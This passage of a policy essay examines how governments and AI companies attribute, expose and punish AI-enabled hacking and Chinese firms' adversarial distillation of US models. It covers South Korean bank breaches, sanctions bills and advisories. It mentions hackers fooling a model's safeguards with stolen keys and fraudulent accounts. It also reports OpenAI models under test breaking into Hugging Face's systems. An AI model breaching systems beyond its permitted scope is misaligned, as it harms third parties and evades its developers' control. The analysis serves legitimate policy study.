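Companies can also go to court. Microsoft sued a group that had stolen customers' credentials for its AI services and sold access to those services. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the identities of two suspects in the United States to avoid disrupting possible criminal investigations. Microsoft had to make its accusations in a signed complaint before a judge, which held it to a stricter standard than publishing a report would have.

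The suit also seems to have unsettled the group. Microsoft said that after the court unsealed the first filings, some suspected members wrote to the company's lawyers to blame one another. These freelancers relied on anonymity and on each other, so they had more reason than a GRU officer to worry about being named.

### What a provider's records can prove

A provider's records can be better evidence of intent than anything a breached company holds. In the Central African case, Anthropic could see the user telling Claude to add pro-Russian talking points to news stories and to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia. A social media company would have seen only the finished posts. But Anthropic needed outside research to find out what happened to the material after it left its service.

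Records are less reliable as evidence of identity. Hackers use stolen API keys, credentials that let a program use a model at the owner's expense, so their activity appears to come from the key's owner. GTG-50029 rotated stolen keys so that its requests blended in with those of legitimate customers. *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (Paris Peace Forum, 2026) describes a grey market in which resellers pool fraudulent accounts and sell access to them. Investigators who trace an account may therefore find a reseller rather than the attacker.

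Providers also have their own interests. A report about dangerous misuse draws attention to how capable the model is, and Anthropic ended its account of GTG-1002 by arguing that defenders need the same abilities. In its September report, it also accused Chinese competitors of copying its models. But admitting that hackers fooled its safeguards for days doesn't make a company look good. The bigger problem is that providers alone decide which cases to publish and how much evidence to show, not that they are likely to invent attacks. The September report improved on this by including technical indicators for several of the hacking cases. Defenders can check these against their own networks, but they still can't see the prompts.

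Attackers who use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, may leave no provider records. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) points out that Anthropic caught GTG-1002 only because the hackers used its platform. The Paris Peace Forum reports that malicious activity is moving towards open-weight models. Firms that monitor networks and devices can still see an intrusion, but they usually can't tell whether the attackers used AI.

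Attackers sometimes leave traces of the AI tools they used. The Korea Times (2026) reported that Genians, a South Korean security firm, had examined 13 malicious files from the North Korean group Kimsuky. Hidden data in some of them listed opencode, an AI coding agent, as the program that had created them. Genians also found signs that the group had tried running language models on its own machines. Anyone can use opencode, so its name in the files is evidence of how the hackers worked but doesn't help identify them.

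### More suspects with similar habits

Investigators have long recognised groups by their tools and habits. They have also treated sophistication as a sign of state involvement, as Otto (2026) notes in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. AI weakens both clues. Hackers who download the same attack software and use the same models will tend to leave similar traces. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of this involvement, and its best example is GTG-50029, one person who used AI and stolen keys to get into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets.

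This matters for deterrence as well as for identifying attackers. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, each additional suspect draws suspicion away from the others. If a student can now run a campaign that once required an intelligence agency, the agency's own campaigns become harder to trace to it.

Some of the old evidence, such as the choice of target, remains useful. AI doesn't change what a state wants to know, and GTG-20006's interest in Ukrainian officials and drone makers points towards Russia whatever software the group used. The target is less helpful when the motive is money, because almost anyone might want to steal from a bank.

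### The South Korean bank breaches

Attacks on South Korean banks in autumn 2026 combined these problems. The breaches came to light on 30 September and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. Shinhan Bank alone reported about 25,000 affected customers. Officials suspected that the attackers had used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that companies can use to test their own defences.

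On 7 October, the security firm CrowdStrike published its findings. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike found the attacker had mainly used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and had also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. CrowdStrike didn't tie the attacks to any group it already knew. It concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, based on the use of ARTEX and Chinese-language prompts.

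ARTEX is weak evidence of the hacker's nationality. *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026) reported that it is a program that can call on several companies' models, not a model itself, and that its code was public. *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)* (김 and 최, 2026) reported that observers had found hundreds of servers around the world running it. The prompts are better evidence, although a hacker who wanted to look Chinese could have had them translated into Chinese.

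The most promising clue came when the attacker made the kind of mistake investigators look for, asking Claude Code for help with a security researcher's résumé that described the results of the hacking. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reports that the request included an age, an education, a town in Guangdong province and a Telegram account. The same Telegram username had appeared in a suspected attack on a Chinese payment company. CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker but said they weren't enough to identify the person definitively.

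There was good reason for caution. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the person first claimed to have been born in September 2007, which would make them 19, and later gave their age as 26. Police had found 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, but most only hid the attacker's tracks. They hadn't decided whether they were looking for one person or an organised group.

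CrowdStrike found the résumé by analysing the attacker's coding sessions and infrastructure, which shows that investigators can recover prompts without a provider's help. Anthropic may never have received some of the requests, because Claude Code can work with other companies' models and the attacker used it with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. If the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, the relevant records would be in China, where South Korean police would struggle to get them.

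South Korea's president said there were signs that the attackers had used AI, but the evidence didn't justify blaming another government. The tool was easier to name. After security firms identified it as ARTEX, its developer stopped updating it and closed its source code, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026). Publicity therefore changed the behaviour of the developer, whom nobody had accused of the attack, but it did little to stop the attackers, because people who already had the code could keep using it.

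### An intrusion without an attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No attacker had intended it, so it was an accident rather than AI misuse, though it might have looked like an attack to the victim.

In such a case, public attribution is useful for establishing why the models could reach another company's systems and who should have stopped them, since there is no hostile planner to deter. Publicity might still push a laboratory to test its models more safely. But the company under scrutiny also holds most of the records, a more serious conflict of interest than when it reports on somebody else's attack. The Paris Peace Forum warns that responsibility becomes harder to assign as models choose more of their own actions. A government that mistook such an accident for a foreign attack could accuse, or even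 retaliate against, an innocent country.

### Proposals for better evidence

Egan and Nie give an older example of how easily people suspect a foreign state. When Australia's online census crashed in 2016, officials and the public speculated about a sophisticated foreign operation. Months later, investigators concluded that a badly built system had failed under an amateur attack. Egan and Nie argue that the United States has no systematic way to find out whether AI contributed to an attack, and they want an AI Security Review Board to investigate major cases.

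Their model is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and company experts from 2022 until the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025. After Chinese state-backed hackers reached US government email through Microsoft's systems in 2023, the board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft. The company accepted responsibility and said it was adopting all 16 of the board's recommendations. Naming and shaming worked in this case, but the board shamed the supplier, which had customers to reassure, rather than the hackers.

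The old board had part-time members and couldn't compel anyone to give evidence. Egan and Nie want the new one to have full-time experts and subpoena power, which could let it check a provider's public claims against the provider's records. That would address the main weakness of the GTG-1002 report. They also want Congress to pass a long-term renewal of a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. When they wrote in February 2026, the law was due to expire that September. Neither measure would produce records of an open-weight model running on a hacker's own computer, although a board could still study the damage.

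The Paris Peace Forum plans to publish an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index, with the first edition due in November 2026, that pools what AI companies and security firms already publish or agree to contribute. AI companies see prompts, network security firms see traffic, and device security firms see what happens on a victim's machine, but they have no common way to mark an incident as involving AI. The Index would measure how much AI helps attackers and whom they harm, which would give governments a better basis for policy than a few striking cases chosen by companies.

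Neither proposal calls for publicly blaming attackers. The Forum prefers studying trends to tracing individual attacks, and Egan and Nie want to explain incidents and correct the failures behind them. Their board could still make later accusations more credible, because a government could cite an independent investigation instead of asking the public to trust an AI company.

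## Naming and punishing companies that copy AI models

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones that behave like the originals. Adversarial distillation means training on the answers of another company's model without permission, on a large scale and through disguised accounts. In 2026 the United States responded to adversarial distillation much as it responds to hacking. American companies published accusations, the White House repeated them, three agencies issued a joint advisory, and members of Congress proposed sanctions and a public list of offenders.

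Whether copying a model this way counts as AI misuse is debatable. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, discussed it alongside cyberattacks, scams and other misuse that AI companies try to detect. A company that does it breaks the provider's rules and lies about who it is. But unlike the hackers of GTG-1002, it doesn't use the model to attack others. It only asks the model questions, so the immediate loss falls on the provider, whose expensive research helps a competitor.

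The argument that copying harms more than the copied company depends on what happens to the copy. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, published in March, warns that copies can lose the original's safety limits and that their abilities are likely to reach the Chinese army, which has signed dozens of contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. This worry is reasonable, though the army could use a good Chinese model whether or not it was trained by copying.

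### The disclosures of February 2026

On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, over 13 million of these came from MiniMax, so DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made up a fairly small share. DeepSeek mostly wanted Claude's reasoning and its judgements of other answers, while the other two focused on programming and using software tools.

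Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is good evidence of intent, because an ordinary customer might also switch, but probably not so fast and on such a scale.

The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Google reported similar attempts on Gemini and said they had increased over the past year. Reports of the same pattern from three companies are more convincing than a report from one, although all three compete with the companies they complained about.

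### From a White House memo to a joint advisory

The White House adopted the accusation on 23 April in a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memo as blaming "foreign entities principally based in China" for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". The White House promised to share information with American companies and help them defend themselves, but on penalties it promised only to "explore a range of measures". In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that this would frighten Chinese laboratories.

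The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. By contrast, officials had confronted Beijing privately before the 2014 charges.

Kratsios made a more specific accusation on 22 July, writing on X that Moonshot had copied Fable, a model Anthropic had only recently released, to build its own K3. He also said that Moonshot had trained its models on advanced American servers. Johnson (2026) notes in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew K3 was a copy. By then Anthropic had also accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of running 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks, more than the three companies named in February combined.

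The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most formal accusation on 8 September 2026, in their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three from February. The agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory described which American models each company had targeted, in most cases with rough dates.

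The intelligence agencies' warning was also meant to help defenders, as advisories about hackers are. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the agencies recommended that American developers improve detection, share intelligence and make "targeted response changes", which means subtly altering the answers they give to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of finding out.

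The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategies. A few months earlier, Just Security, which strongly favours punishing the companies, had conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. Token counts can't resolve the question, because large models train on trillions of tokens, and a few billion could be either a minor addition or the data from which the model learned to reason.

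### Awareness is not direction

The agencies wrote that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is much weaker than saying the government ordered the copying. Knowing about a company's conduct doesn't make a state legally responsible for it, and the agencies said only that the government likely knew.

A state's awareness of the copying could also matter, because UN members agreed in 2015 to a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. The norm would apply only if the copying were such an act, and no treaty or agreed norm classifies breaking an AI company's terms of service as one.

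The Next Web noted the advisory's careful wording and advised readers not to read it as a stronger claim, but others did. Defense One wrote that "China" was trying to get at the secrets of American models, although the advisory's title refers to "China-based" companies. In November two House committees wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The exaggeration here came from outside the agencies that wrote the advisory, whereas with QTFY the Justice Department itself had overstated the case.

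The weaker claim may be more useful for changing behaviour. These companies have a reputation to protect because they sell products under their own names and want foreign customers.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

A bill introduced on 15 April would turn such accusations into a regular procedure. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, has four main steps:

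1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department and other agencies assess which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, who sold them fraudulent accounts, and whether any government gave them material help.
2. The State Department publishes the attackers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", where they can stay for up to five years.
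3. Within 210 days, a committee of agencies led by the Commerce Department votes on whether to add attackers and their account suppliers to the Entity List.
4. The President may impose blocking sanctions on them, but doesn't have to.

The text seems to limit the Entity List vote to attacks that officials identify after the first assessment. If so, a company on the public list would have a reason to stop its attacks, because it could still avoid export controls by doing so. Just Security argues similarly for leaving sanctions optional, because a President who can delay or withhold them has something to bargain with.

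The definition of an attack is broad. It covers copying through false credentials or by getting around access controls, but also copying that breaks terms of service forbidding customers to train other models on the outputs. A foreign company that paid for access under its own name could therefore end up on a list of "attackers". Officials may infer its purpose from the volume and timing of its requests. The introduced text has no procedure for contesting a listing. It also forbids the State Department from publishing a provider's confidential information without permission, so the public might see a company's name but not the evidence against it. However, the agencies would have to send Congress an unclassified report of their findings, which is more than the public gets with most sanctions.

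The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby (2026), a site that tracks bills. Just Security said Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. As of early December, there was no known vote by the full House.

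### A plan for sanctions in three phases

The March article in Just Security argued that the executive branch needn't wait for Congress. In the first phase of the article's plan, the Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List and, by default, refuse licences to supply them.

In the second phase, the President would declare an emergency over the copying of American models. American cloud companies could then no longer rent computing power for AI training to the three laboratories, and the Treasury could freeze the property of individual executives and engineers, and of sellers of fraudulent accounts. If the laboratories kept copying models, Washington would move to the third phase, imposing full blocking sanctions on them and threatening foreign cloud companies that kept serving them. At each phase, Washington would tell the companies what they could do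 to ease the pressure. According to the article, starting with the harshest penalty would invite retaliation and use up Washington's leverage.

The plan leaves criminal charges aside, partly because the United States could rarely arrest anyone in China. Prosecutors could also struggle to charge theft of trade secrets, because it is unclear whether model outputs available to any user can be secrets. A charge of unauthorised access fits the use of false accounts better, but it would also be hard to enforce. Adding a company to the Entity List requires only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests.

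Sanctions are quicker partly because they require less proof, but they lose the main benefit of the cyber indictments, which was the detailed evidence they made public. The accusations against Moonshot in particular would benefit from such evidence.

Z.AI's case is a rough test of the first phase. The Commerce Department put the company, then generally known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. According to The Next Web, the September advisory accused it of copying GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, taking billions of tokens by mid-2026. The listing was not meant to stop copying, but it evidently left Z.AI able to copy and may have left it with less to lose. Just Security acknowledges that listed companies can use chips in other countries and set up new subsidiaries within weeks.

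### DeepSeek and the engineer from Google

Punishing DeepSeek was harder politically. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that a committee of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025, but that the Trump administration had held off because it feared escalating tensions with Beijing. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) links the delay to President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping.

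The complaint was that DeepSeek had helped China's military and intelligence services, and the committee had decided before the February disclosures, so this was not a refusal to punish copying itself. It still shows how much the threat of sanctions depends on diplomacy. The threat helped persuade Xi to make concessions before a summit in 2015, but the United States held back before another summit in 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation.

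On 19 October the State Department did impose sanctions in a more conventional case of theft, targeting five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that they were a start-up he had founded, an investor that had given it seed money, and three entities linked to the investor. A jury had convicted Ding in January of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. The judge later dismissed the espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal.

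OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) cites a law against trade secret theft as the legal basis for the sanctions. Just Security had advised against using the same law for distillation because it is unclear whether a model's outputs are trade secrets. In Ding's case, a jury had already found that he stole trade secrets, though it hadn't judged the investors. The companies were also much less important to China than DeepSeek. Even so, Beijing called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

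### Law, hypocrisy and retaliation

It isn't obvious which law distillation breaks, though American officials call it theft. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, recommended that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service, which suggests that existing law doesn't clearly do so. There is no agreed international norm against it either. China's 2015 promise covered hacking, and a customer who misuses a model's answers hasn't obviously hacked anything. The best reply to these objections is that the companies lied on a huge scale to get access. Other countries would more readily support a rule against such deception than one against breaking whatever terms American companies write.

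Critics also point out that American laboratories trained their own models on other people's work. Elon Musk said Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", and several lawsuits make similar complaints. Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that authors can sue American laboratories in American courts, and that the government has a security interest whatever the laboratories did. These arguments adequately defend American sanctions but are less likely to shame anyone, because a foreign publisher whose books were used to train Claude without permission may not care much about these distinctions.

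China has consistently denied the accusations. In April its embassy said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reports, and in September an embassy spokesman called the advisory an attack on China's AI development. In July the state-run China Daily carried a warning to Washington in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). None of these responses explains the accounts that Anthropic says it found. If China retaliates, Just Security expects it to restrict exports of critical minerals, because American AI companies sell little in China. Such restrictions would hurt a much larger part of the American economy.

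Sanctions could also hurt Americans who use Chinese models. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. All three companies use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. Just Security accepts that blocking sanctions would raise difficult questions for such businesses, and recommends that the government give them exemptions and time to adjust. Sanctions also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and other Chinese laboratories can learn from it.

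The committees' report includes recommendations under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", but much of its advice is about reducing American dependence on Chinese models. Its 12 recommendations include supporting American open-weight models, recording which models a product contains, and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security had already banned DeepSeek from the computer systems of civilian federal agencies in October.

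### Whether the copying stopped

The dates of the accusations and of the reported campaigns give little sign that naming worked.

| Company | When accused | Reported campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | January 2025, by a White House adviser; February 2026, by Anthropic and OpenAI | From late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026, by Anthropic | From mid-2025; copying of Fable, alleged in July 2026 |
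| MiniMax | February 2026, by Anthropic | Before the accusation; no later one reported |
| Alibaba | By July 2026, by Anthropic | Late 2025; six weeks of activity that Anthropic reported in 2026 |
| StepFun | September 2026, in the advisory | Late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | September 2026, in the advisory | By mid-2026 |

Moonshot is the clearest case. Fable was still new in July, so if Kratsios was right, Moonshot kept copying American models after Anthropic named it in February. Z.AI apparently did the same after seeing three of its rivals accused. But the evidence about Moonshot's later conduct is a social media post by an official who didn't say how he knew.

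The table also can't show whether the companies would have copied even more if nobody had named them. Providers looked harder for copying as the year went on, so they would have found more of it even if the amount had stayed the same. Each new American model also gave Chinese companies another reason to copy. FireEye could count Chinese break-ins month by month before and after the 2014 indictment, but these accusations cover different periods and different American models.

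There are better signs of change since September, but naming is not the most likely cause. According to Zhou, Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the amount of its models' reasoning that copiers could extract by 90 to 99%. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who said Z.AI missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, partly because such safeguards were working. Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month.

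New export controls may slow Chinese companies further. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes a November rule meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule applies whether or not a company has copied anything, so Moonshot can't avoid it by not copying.

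Public accusations may have helped indirectly by encouraging American companies to defend themselves. Anthropic wants other providers to adopt similar safeguards, because otherwise the copying will move to whichever service is least protected. That requires rivals to exchange information about suspicious accounts, but in April they were still sharing little because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Just Security wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify what is allowed, as they did for cyber-security information in 2014.
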